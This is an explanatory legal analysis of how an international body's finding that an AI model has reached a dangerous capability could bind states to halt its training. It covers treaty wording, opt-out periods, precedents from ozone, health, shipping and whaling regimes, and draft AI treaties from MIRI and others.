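# When an International Finding Can Oblige States to Stop AI Training

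## What a trigger finding is and what it means for one to bind

A conditional halt on AI training lets companies keep building more capable AI systems until a stated event occurs, then requires them to stop. Training is the stage in which a developer (the company or other body that conducts the training run) processes vast amounts of data on specialised chips to form a model's abilities. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, one run can take months. The event that triggers the halt is a model gaining a particular capability. For instance, states might agree that nobody should train further once a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or can carry out AI research without human help.

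A trigger finding is an international body's formal determination that a model has reached a capability named in the agreement. Proposals for a conditional halt give this decision to an international body because the developer has a great deal of money in the training run and is a poor judge. The halt that follows a finding may stop one run or a whole class of runs.

By September 2026, some heads of leading AI developers were asking for a slower pace. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving details. Companies can slow down on a mutual promise, without international law, but a government that wants to count on its rivals'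 developers stopping too needs something firmer than a promise. For that government, it matters a great deal whether the body's finding obliges anyone to act.

### From the finding to the stopped run

Suppose that forty states have joined an agreement, and its technical body is monitoring a model being trained in one of them. Four things must happen before training stops: the body makes a trigger finding, the finding places the states under a duty, the government of the country where the developer works orders it to stop under that country's law, and the developer complies. Each step depends on the one before, and different people can prevent each one.

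A trigger finding may come too late or not at all. Most of the evidence about a model in training is on the developer's computers, so a body without access has little evidence to assess. Even with access, its experts may disagree over whether a test result shows the capability or only something close to it. If governments vote on the finding, a few may block one that the scientists support. A four-month evaluation would also finish too late to stop a three-month training run.

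A finding may also create no duty. The agreement may give the body only a power to advise, or the state that hosts the developer may never have joined, or may have joined and then used a right to object. In these cases, the host state can ignore even a scientifically sound finding without breaking any law.

The third link fails when a government has the duty but lacks the domestic power to carry it out. In most countries, an official cannot close a private data centre solely on the basis of an international committee's finding. The official needs implementing law, meaning domestic legislation or regulation that turns the state's international duty into a duty on people and companies. A parliament may refuse to pass such a law, or may define the forbidden training so narrowly that the law does not cover the run in question. A court may suspend an order to stop training while the developer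 appeals.

The developer may still continue training in secret, move the work to a country outside the agreement, or split the run into pieces too small to meet the legal definition. A fine smaller than the value of the finished model would do little to deter it.

A developer can stop a training run voluntarily, and a government can order a stop without an international finding. Both routes are shorter, but a binding international finding has one advantage over them because it gives each government a duty to all the others to stop the run, and they can hold it to account.

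### Advice, a duty to meet, a duty to stop

The second link depends on what effect states gave the finding when they wrote the agreement. The three main possibilities differ in what a state would have to do, on the day after the finding, to break the law.

If a finding only advises states to stop AI training, they have no legal duty to do so. Lawyers call this kind of finding a recommendation. It can still influence decisions. A minister who wants to stop a training run can cite it, and a minister who does not may have to explain the refusal in public, although the refusal is lawful.

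An agreement may instead oblige states to meet once the body has made its finding. A state that stayed away would break the law, but one that attended would comply even if the training run continued. Any stop would need a fresh agreement at the meeting, which every government there could decline. A duty to meet does force governments to take a position by a certain date, which is useful if they would otherwise say nothing. The drawback is that the developer can keep training throughout the talks.

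Under the third kind of agreement, the finding obliges states to stop the training, and a state breaks the law by letting the run continue. This is the only kind in which the finding is a binding decision on the halt itself. A binding decision is an act of an international body that states must carry out because they consented in advance to the body's power. Politicians and journalists use "oversight" and "international control" for all three kinds, so the verbs in an agreement's text are a better guide to which kind it is than the headline.

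### Where the duty comes from

No world parliament can legislate for states, and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A state can consent to a particular rule, such as a ban on a certain weapon, or it can agree in advance to be bound by a body's later decisions, which may include ones it argued and voted against. Members of the United Nations gave this second kind of consent in the UN Charter, which makes certain Security Council decisions binding on them. A trigger finding with the force of an order would need the same kind of consent, because nobody can know at the time of signing which model will cross the line or whose it will be.

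Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires states that have consented to be bound by a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Good faith rules out evasion as well as open defiance. A government that ordered a training run to stop and then licensed the same computation as a "software test" would break this rule even if it had kept to the letter of the agreement.

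Under Article 27, a state may not invoke its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, which is the excuse governments would be most likely to use. If a treaty obliges a state to halt a training run and its parliament votes down the bill that would have given ministers the power to do so, the state is still in breach. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. However, governments and courts generally treat both articles as customary law, which applies to states through general practice whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

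A duty is binding if breaching it is unlawful. When a state breaches one, other states may demand that it stop, claim reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to an earlier unlawful act. But no international police force will enforce the duty. Article 27 also governs only the state's relations with other states, and does not give domestic officials any power that domestic law withholds. A state can therefore be in clear breach of a treaty while a developer on its territory continues training legally under domestic law.

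That odd result arises because treaties normally bind states, not companies. The parties to a treaty are the states (and sometimes the international organisations) that consented to it. A developer is not a party, and most international bodies have no court or inspectorate with authority over it. So states promise one another to control the people and firms under their jurisdiction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each party must forbid persons on its territory to do what the treaty forbids to the party itself, and must back the ban with criminal law. International criminal courts, however, try individuals, and the institutions of the European Union can address some decisions directly to companies because the member states gave the Union that power. A treaty on AI training could create similar direct authority over developers, but its members would first have to agree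 to it.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to order states to halt AI training, though private researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. Governments have come closest to the idea of a trigger in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement of 21 September 2026 published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led it, and 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. The statement calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

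Some press coverage made the statement sound stronger than it was. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described it as a call for "binding international government oversight", but the word "binding" does not appear in it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) was more accurate in describing "a possible international oversight body". The leaders only asked other governments to explore an institution. With exactly the powers they listed, it could call governments together after a model had crossed a threshold. The leaders left open whether governments would have to come, so the design lies somewhere between advice and a duty to meet. They described only testing before deployment as mandatory, in a paragraph addressed to companies, and such testing can take place after training is over.

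The UN already has a body that makes findings about AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The resolution requires its annual summary report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what they must do about it. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, not to test partly trained models, and the Assembly confined it to the non-military domain. It would also be a slow source of trigger findings, because it produces one main report a year and updates the Assembly no more than twice a year.

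The Assembly can reconsider these terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel's creation, told Stokel-Walker that the review might "potentially give it more teeth", and that he expected little material change until then. Member states can also propose new resolutions at any time. By either route, however, the General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters of this kind. A stronger mandate could give the panel more access and faster reports, but a duty to stop training would still require a treaty or a Security Council decision.

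Singapore has raised the possibility of a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention did, and leaves most of the hard obligations to later agreements. Parties would have legal duties from the start, though probably general ones. Balakrishnan did not want the convention to be used to impose a halt. Garekar quoted him as saying that it is "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He also asked for mechanisms to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave, which leaves some room for narrower orders.

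Developers appear in only one of these texts. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published the next day. The signatories cited the September call and a Security Council meeting on AI of 23 September among the efforts they were building on. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. The developers committed to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training".

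This is the most direct promise about the fourth link in any of the documents, but the companies promised only to have a way to stop, not to use it when an international body makes a finding. The declaration gives no such body a role, and the safety standards it mentions are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. The signatories committed to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems, and they saw value in stronger arrangements for reporting serious incidents. On a new cooperation mechanism, they spoke only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A warning passed on in this way could alert other governments to a dangerous model, but the declaration does not require a halt in response. The Dutch government files the document as a diplomatic statement, and the text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, which would usually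 show that states mean to make a treaty. The word "commit" recurs throughout, but in a text of this kind it most likely carries only political weight.

Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, and together they host most of the developers that a halt would have to reach. Nighat Dad, a former member of a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes are "with a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". The Inquirer reported that a US delegate objected to how the UN had chosen the scientific panel and warned that Washington "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". China has been warmer towards international institutions, and according to Völkerrechtsblog, in July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose one for AI.

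The United States and China have agreed on little so far. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the two governments' statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Officials could use the channel to report that a model had reached a dangerous capability, but nothing in the announcement would oblige the other government to act, or even to meet. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that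 the two sides would exchange practices for testing models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) described this arrangement as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned there that rules on AI could hold back innovation, while Xi urged that people keep control of the technology. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), the one guardrail that Bessent spelled out afterwards is that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That promise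 covers the use of AI in war and would not stop a developer from training a model of any capability. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne listed import duties and the tariff truce as the unfinished business.

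## How a treaty clause turns a finding into an obligation

It is easier to judge the legal force of the private researchers' draft treaties after taking a simpler, invented clause apart:

> If the Agency determines that a model in training can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, each Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction stop training that model within 72 hours, and do not resume until the Agency withdraws its determination.

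### The parts of the clause

"The Agency" is the body that decides, but an institution's name alone is often too vague, because an agency has a director, technical staff and usually a council of governments. Unless the treaty specifies which of these must make the finding, a government that dislikes the result can argue that the wrong people decided.

The operative verb is "shall ensure". In treaties, "shall" normally marks a duty, "may" a power or a permission, and "should" something that the parties want but have not promised. When an international body addresses states, "decides", "orders" and "requires" point to a binding decision, while "recommends", "urges" and "invites" point to advice. However, a body cannot give itself power through its choice of verb, so a committee that can only advise still produces recommendations if it writes "orders". Article 31 of the Vienna Convention also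 requires lawyers to interpret a treaty's words by their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose.

The word "ensure" imposes a weaker duty than it seems to. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It concluded that a state with a duty "to ensure" that a company obeys the rules must do its utmost, but need not guarantee the result. By that reasoning, a government that passed a good law and inspected the data centre would probably have complied with the invented clause even if a developer deceived it and carried on training. To make the state answer for the result, negotiators would have to write something like "no training of that model shall take place in the territory of any Party".

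Because the clause addresses "each Party", it covers the state where the developer is training and any other party to which the work might move. Like most treaty clauses, it imposes no duties directly on companies. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) expected states to do most of the enforcement even under a treaty that did impose such duties.

Without the 72-hour deadline, the host state could claim for weeks that it was still preparing to act. The wording on when the halt ends matters as much. Under the invented clause, the halt continues until the Agency withdraws its determination, so a deadlock in the Agency would keep the training stopped. If the halt lapsed after 90 days unless the Agency renewed it, the same deadlock would let the training restart.

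A state can also escape the obligation by leaving the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to end. Their exit terms mainly covered states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. For a treaty limiting AI training, Finke recommended allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A rival outside the treaty might build a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to be free to respond. A halt would still bind the departing state during the notice period, but a developer could wait for that period to end.

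### Orders and activated duties

Under the invented clause, states that join the treaty accept the duty to stop, and the Agency only establishes the fact that triggers it. Negotiators could instead leave that duty out and give the Agency the power to order a halt: "If the Agency considers that a training run poses a serious danger, it may order the Party concerned to halt the run, and the Party shall carry out the order."

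Either wording can put a state under a binding duty, but a power to order requires states to delegate more. They let the Agency decide whether to stop a run, which run to stop and for how long, and its order creates a new duty. With an activated duty, the states made those choices themselves when they negotiated the treaty. The Agency only makes the finding that triggers the duty, much as a doctor certifies a death but inheritance law determines who gets the house. A government that objects to taking instructions from foreign officials therefore has less reason to object to an activated duty.

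The drawback is that the Agency could not exempt a run that met the definition but was harmless, for example because a government laboratory was training the model on an isolated network to design vaccines. It also could not stop a run that was dangerous in a way the negotiators had not foreseen.

The vaguer the triggering fact, the less the two techniques differ. An official who counts the arithmetic operations in a training run has little discretion. One who must decide whether a model is "dangerous" is in effect deciding whether the training stops, even if the treaty calls this a finding of fact. Finke saw the same difficulty with an expert council that would decide when to relax limits on training. If the council had to forecast how likely a catastrophe was, governments that weighed the risks differently would see it as a limit on their sovereignty, and fewer would join. Finke proposed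 instead that the council judge narrower questions that the governments had chosen beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a finding that halts training.

Negotiators must also decide whether the finding is conclusive. If the duty arises when a model "can guide an amateur", the Agency's finding is only evidence, and a state may let the run continue while it argues that the test was flawed, at the risk of having been in breach all along. If the duty arises when the Agency "determines" this, the state must stop the run even if it is sure that the Agency is mistaken. A conclusive finding is much more likely to stop a run in time when only weeks remain, but it also gives the Agency some of the power that an activated duty was meant to keep from it.

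### Ozone: binding decisions by governments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) can bind states to technical changes that they voted against. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. Under Article 2(9), reprinted in the *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), the parties "may decide" on the basis of those assessments to adjust the controls on listed chemicals, but they are free not to act. If they do decide on an adjustment, subparagraph (d) makes the decision "binding on all Parties". According to the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision enters into force six months after the UN circulates it, unless the parties set another date.

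There is no opt-out period. A party that opposed an adjustment has the same duty as one that proposed it, and can escape only by leaving the Protocol, which takes a year's notice. On 7 December 1995, for example, the parties adopted adjustments in Vienna, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) informed governments that those on three groups of chemicals would bind every party from 5 August 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* went as far as printing the adjustments of 1992 in place of the original articles. The parties have used the power often: UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, a list kept by the UN Environment Programme, includes rounds from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997. (Force in domestic courts is a separate matter, and an American appeals court took a narrow view of another kind of Protocol decision in 2006.)

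Through this power, states delegated control over how fast to phase out chemicals already on the Protocol's lists, but kept the choice of which chemicals to add. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting. The operative words of UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* are "decides to adopt", and no ratification followed. The amendment had to wait for states to ratify it.

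An AI treaty could use the same method to lower a limit on computing power that it already contained. The six months are only a default, so the parties could choose 48 hours instead. But the Protocol is a weaker precedent for a halt. An adjustment is a general rule that every state has months to prepare for, while a trigger finding would apply to one or two states within days and stop a company's most valuable project. The ozone experts also can't bind states themselves, because governments have to meet and decide before a scientific assessment leads to any duty.

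### Health: a formal finding that leads to advice

The World Health Organization's (WHO) findings look much more like trigger findings. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, its Director-General can determine, after hearing an expert committee, that an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. In February 2025, the Director-General agreed with the committee that mpox still met the criteria and issued revised temporary recommendations, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025).

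One official thus made a formal finding, using criteria set out in a binding instrument, but the finding produced only advice. The text circulated by PAHO (2023), the WHO's office for the Americas, defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice". Governments considered a proposal to delete "non-binding" when they last revised the Regulations, but in 2024 they kept it. The recommendations also lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

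WHO recommendations do have an indirect legal use. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* describes them as a benchmark for national measures, including the stricter ones that Article 43 allows. A state whose stricter measures seriously disrupt international travel or trade must give the WHO its reasons.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, defines a "pandemic emergency" (WHO, 2025). A communicable disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require rapid international action. But in Article 22 the negotiators ruled out any power to give orders based on that finding. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, nothing in the agreement gives the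 WHO authority to "direct, order, alter, or prescribe national laws or policies", or to mandate specific actions such as travel bans.

This disclaimer limits what the WHO's officials can order, but it does not cancel promises that others make in advance. Article 12 provides for contracts under which vaccine manufacturers make part of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency. The Director-General could not order a lockdown, but could activate the manufacturers' duty under these contracts by determining that there was an emergency. Governments that refuse to take orders from the WHO may therefore accept duties that its findings activate, at least where the duty is to supply medicine. Halting a country's leading AI projects would be a far greater sacrifice, and even the vaccine arrangement is unfinished, because states cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly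 has adopted an annex with the details.

### MIRI's order to pause

Private researchers have gone further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The earlier version of its proposed treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters admit they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so foreign ministry lawyers would presumably close some of its gaps.

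Most of the stopping under this draft requires no finding, because Article IV bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that leading models had already passed by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may go ahead if developers' governments report them to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can monitor them. The power to pause is part of this monitoring regime, so it supplements a ban, whereas a conditional halt would let frontier training continue until a finding triggered the halt.

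If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can "issue an order to pause" one run, or a whole class of runs, for as long as it considers the training unsafe. "Order" is strong wording, and because "worrisome" is undefined, the agency has very wide discretion over when to issue one. The clause gives this power to the agency as a whole, but Article III divides the agency into a conference of all parties, a 15-member council and a technical secretariat. A government could claim that only the council may issue such an order, and that one from the secretariat is void. The clause also sets no deadline for obeying an order and no date on which it expires.

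The clause also does not specify who must obey a pause order. Nothing in Article IV obliges the parties to carry one out, so the duty has to come from Article I, which requires each party to "implement and carry out" the treaty's obligations and measures. Given the ordinary meaning of "order", a court would most likely find that the host state must obey. Adding a sentence such as "each Party shall give immediate effect to these orders" would remove the doubt.

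Article XI is worded more carefully. If the council finds that a state has violated the treaty, it can "require" extra monitoring, restrictions on AI work or the surrender of AI hardware. It can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" protective actions, which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes. The difference is almost certainly deliberate, because the verbs appear side by side in one list. A violator must therefore surrender its hardware if the council requires it, while other states can choose whether to impose sanctions or take protective actions. A recommendation to take protective actions has little legal effect, because Article XII already permits any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to take them.

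The draft's boldest delegation is to a single official, the Director-General, who may change the computing thresholds immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval. If a developer is lawfully running a training job of 5 × 10²³ operations and the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³, Article IV immediately forbids that run and the host state must stop it. The Director-General does not have to order anyone to act or find anything wrong with that particular model. By comparison, an ozone adjustment would normally take a vote or a consensus of governments, followed by a six-month wait.

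The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also contains activated duties. A party that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it without waiting for an order. Under Article VII, if the agency assesses that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what AI hardware is doing, the hardware "must be powered off". As in the invented clause, an international body makes an assessment and the treaty sets the consequence. But this assessment is about how well inspectors can see what the chips are doing, not about a model's capabilities.

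### Can an order bind a state that can veto it?

In November 2025, MIRI published a second version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but kept limits on computing because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They also kept the pause clause almost word for word, but gave the power it grants to a "Coalition Technical Body" under a council, initially the United States and China. Each council member can veto the body's decisions.

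The draft sets no time limit for a veto and leaves open whether an order applies in the meantime. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's decisions must "survive" a possible veto, which suggests that an order takes effect at once and lapses if a council member vetoes it. If so, the order binds the United States and China, but either can end its duty to comply by casting a veto. Suppose the technical body orders a pause at a data centre in Texas on Monday. The United States must stop the training run that day, but the duty ends if it vetoes the order on Tuesday. If it neither stops the run nor casts a veto, it is in breach.

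Some lawyers would not call this an obligation. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957 that a state has accepted no legal obligation if it alone decides whether the obligation exists. A veto differs slightly, because the duty exists until the state formally ends it, and the other council member will know who ended it. An order might therefore embarrass a government that had hoped to ignore the problem quietly, but a government willing to veto within the hour would never have to stop training.

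Ignoring an order would also have few consequences within the agreement. The council takes its active decisions by consensus, so it could not find the United States in violation, or require it to surrender hardware, unless the United States agreed. Ignoring the order would still be a legal breach, but other states would have to respond outside the council.

France, with no seat on the council, would have no veto and no opt-out period, and a pause order would bind it unless the United States or China blocked the order. The council could also amend the agreement by consensus of its members, so two governments could rewrite the duties of all the others. Parties to the Montreal Protocol never delegated anything so broad. To leave, France would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large clusters of AI chips or hand them over. The agreement would thus require very little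 delegation from the two states with the most frontier developers and a great deal from everyone else.

The United States and China have more control over each other's training runs before the runs start than afterward. A monitored run cannot start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can block the other's run by withholding approval. Once training has started, either country can keep its own run going by vetoing a pause order.

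Scher and colleagues also reworded many duties. In Article I, for instance, each party "does not develop" superintelligence, where the earlier draft had "shall not develop". Diplomats writing in English often avoid "shall" when they want a political arrangement and not a treaty, so a reluctant government might now cite the change as evidence that it never meant to be bound. The argument would probably fail, because the text still provides for entry into force and withdrawal, and the parties still "shall report" large training runs.

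### The power to pause in a conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed something much closer to a conditional halt. Developers could train above a computing threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, audited the models during development. Under the paper's list of provisions, if the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused", and the states bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing this. This is an activated duty, because the institutes make the finding and the states do the pausing. The abstract sounds more like a power to order, since it gives an international network of these institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable".

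The paper gives advice on what a treaty ought to contain and uses "should" throughout, so it is fairer to assume that negotiators would change the word to "shall" than to take it literally and treat the pause as a recommendation. Under the Seabed Disputes Chamber's reading of "ensure", states would then be obliged to make their best efforts to stop the training.

"Unacceptable risk" is also a broad trigger. It covers loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use, and the institutes would have to judge how much risk is too much. States would therefore delegate nearly as much authority as if they gave the institutes the power to issue orders. It is also unclear whose judgement would count. If the institute in the developer's own country could decide alone, the finding would not be international.

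The provisions leave a more serious gap when test results are inconclusive. Under them, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the pause follows only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe model testing as an immature science, and cite the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Institutes may often be unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to determine that it is dangerous, and as the provisions are written, training could then continue.

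If the drafters want doubt to be enough to stop a training run, they could make the duty to stop apply at each agreed checkpoint until the institutes approve further training. These checkpoints would be easy to place because the institutes would already be testing models at intervals during development. Developers would resist the delays caused by a slow or divided network, but no state could keep a run going merely by disputing the evidence of danger.

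## Opt-out periods and the time a finding takes to bind

Even if a treaty makes a trigger finding binding, it may let the host state avoid the obligation by objecting within a set time, called the opt-out period. In most treaties, the decision binds no state until this period ends, and the training run may have finished by then.

### How silence became consent

Opt-out periods solved the problem of governments being slow to accept treaty amendments. Under older shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea from 1966 to 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. This was probably due more to inertia than to opposition, since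 governments included the same amendments in a new treaty, known as SOLAS, in 1974.

SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules, which means that a party counts as consenting to an amendment unless it objects before the opt-out period ends. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, works the same way. According to IMO, two-thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt the amendment, which opens a period of at least ten months for objections. The amendment fails for everyone if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later and binds every party except those that objected.

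Governments accept this arrangement because it places little burden on them. They can concentrate on the few amendments they object to and ignore the rest. Each new rule applies to their own shipowners and their rivals' from the same date, usually within 18 to 24 months, and a government that finds a rule intolerable can still refuse it. Ministers may also like avoiding a vote in parliament, though legislators have reason to complain about that.

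Under the SOLAS text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, if a state objects, other states need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matter in dispute. The ships' owners may then have trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, during which its certificates remain valid.

### Waiting times in six treaties

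The table gives the time between the notice of a decision and the day it binds.

| Treaty | Who decides | Time before the decision binds | What one state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention (1946) | International Whaling Commission | 90 days; up to about 210 if a state objects | Object, and stay exempt until it withdraws the objection |
| Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) | UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs | 180 days | Refuse the full controls, but not the minimum ones |
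| SOLAS (1974), most technical rules | IMO's Maritime Safety Committee | 30 months by default, 18 at the least | Object, or postpone for up to a year |
| MARPOL (1973), technical rules | IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee | 16 months at the least | Object |
| Chicago Convention (1944), civil aviation standards | Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization | Three months, or longer if the Council chooses | Notify a "difference" and keep its own rule |
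| International Health Regulations, amendments | World Health Assembly | 12 months | Reject or enter a reservation within ten months |

The whaling figure varies because one government's objection delays the decision for all. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (2019), an objection in the first 90 days adds another 90 days. If a further objection arrives late in the second period, the other governments have 30 days from its receipt to object too. The extensions protect a government that stayed silent because it expected its competitors to accept the same limit.

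The psychotropics convention has the most demanding opt-out. When the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds a substance to one of the convention's lists, a state may refuse the full controls only by citing exceptional circumstances and giving its reasons in writing. It must still apply minimum controls, which vary by list. For a newly controlled drug on the strictest list, these include licensing manufacturers and traders, requiring medical prescriptions, and limiting import and export.

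Aviation standards can take effect almost as fast as whaling limits, but they are the easiest to opt out of. A state that finds a standard impracticable can tell the organisation that its own practice differs. It cannot do this over the high seas, where the international rules of the air apply without national variations under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention.

Under the International Health Regulations, the finding of an emergency takes effect at once, while amendments to the Regulations are subject to a waiting period. In 2022, governments agreed to shorten the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change under the existing 18-month rule.

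WHO notified governments of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, which under the new period gave them until 19 July 2025 to opt out. The United States did so on 18 July, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio and health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that it was rejecting the amendments, saying they threatened its sovereignty over health policy. WHO's recommendations remained non-binding under the amendments. A government that opts out of a text that leaves recommendations non-binding would very likely opt out of an order to stop its leading AI developer.

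### The whaling moratorium

Whaling is the best-documented case of states opting out of a halt. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. All seven could then object, but only Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, an entry in a database of environmental treaties. The moratorium came into force on 3 February 1983 for every other member, including Iceland, whose parliament decided by a single vote not to object.

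Peru withdrew its objection within months, but Japan did so only under American pressure. The Commission has no power to impose sanctions, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) notes, so Congress had enacted some. If the Secretary of Commerce certified that a country was undermining the whaling limits, the government had to cut that country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half, and the President could ban its fish products. Japan's catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whaling. In 1984, Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988 if the United States did not certify it.

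Conservation groups sued to force the certification anyway and won in the lower courts. Japan then made its promise conditional on the Supreme Court reversing those rulings, which the Court did in June 1986. Japan's objection ended in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. Meanwhile, American boats were taking over the Alaskan fishing grounds, so the threat that had persuaded Japan soon became much weaker.

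Norway held out longer. Its whaling commissioner told American diplomats in 1985 that the prime minister did not usually bow to outside pressure when Norway was meeting its international obligations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Norway to the Department of State*. The next year Norway gave way in part, announcing that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season. President Reagan withheld sanctions in response, according to his message in the Reagan Library (1986). But Norway never withdrew its objection, and in 1993 it lawfully started hunting minke whales again. Clinton (1993), in *Message to the Congress on Whaling Activities of Norway*, reported that the Secretary of Commerce had certified Norway for this. President Clinton considered sanctions justified but put them off. The United States never imposed them, and Norway still hunts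 whales.

The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, and Russia has not resumed it, though it maintains the objection. Iceland, which had not objected to the moratorium in 1982, left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to it. The Dutch Treaty Database records protests from Argentina and the Netherlands, and a statement by Mexico that it would not regard Iceland as a party. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

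The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986 (AWI, 2018). Opt-outs account for only part of this total, because Japan did most of its whaling under scientific research permits. That whaling led to a case at the International Court of Justice and eventually to Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission.

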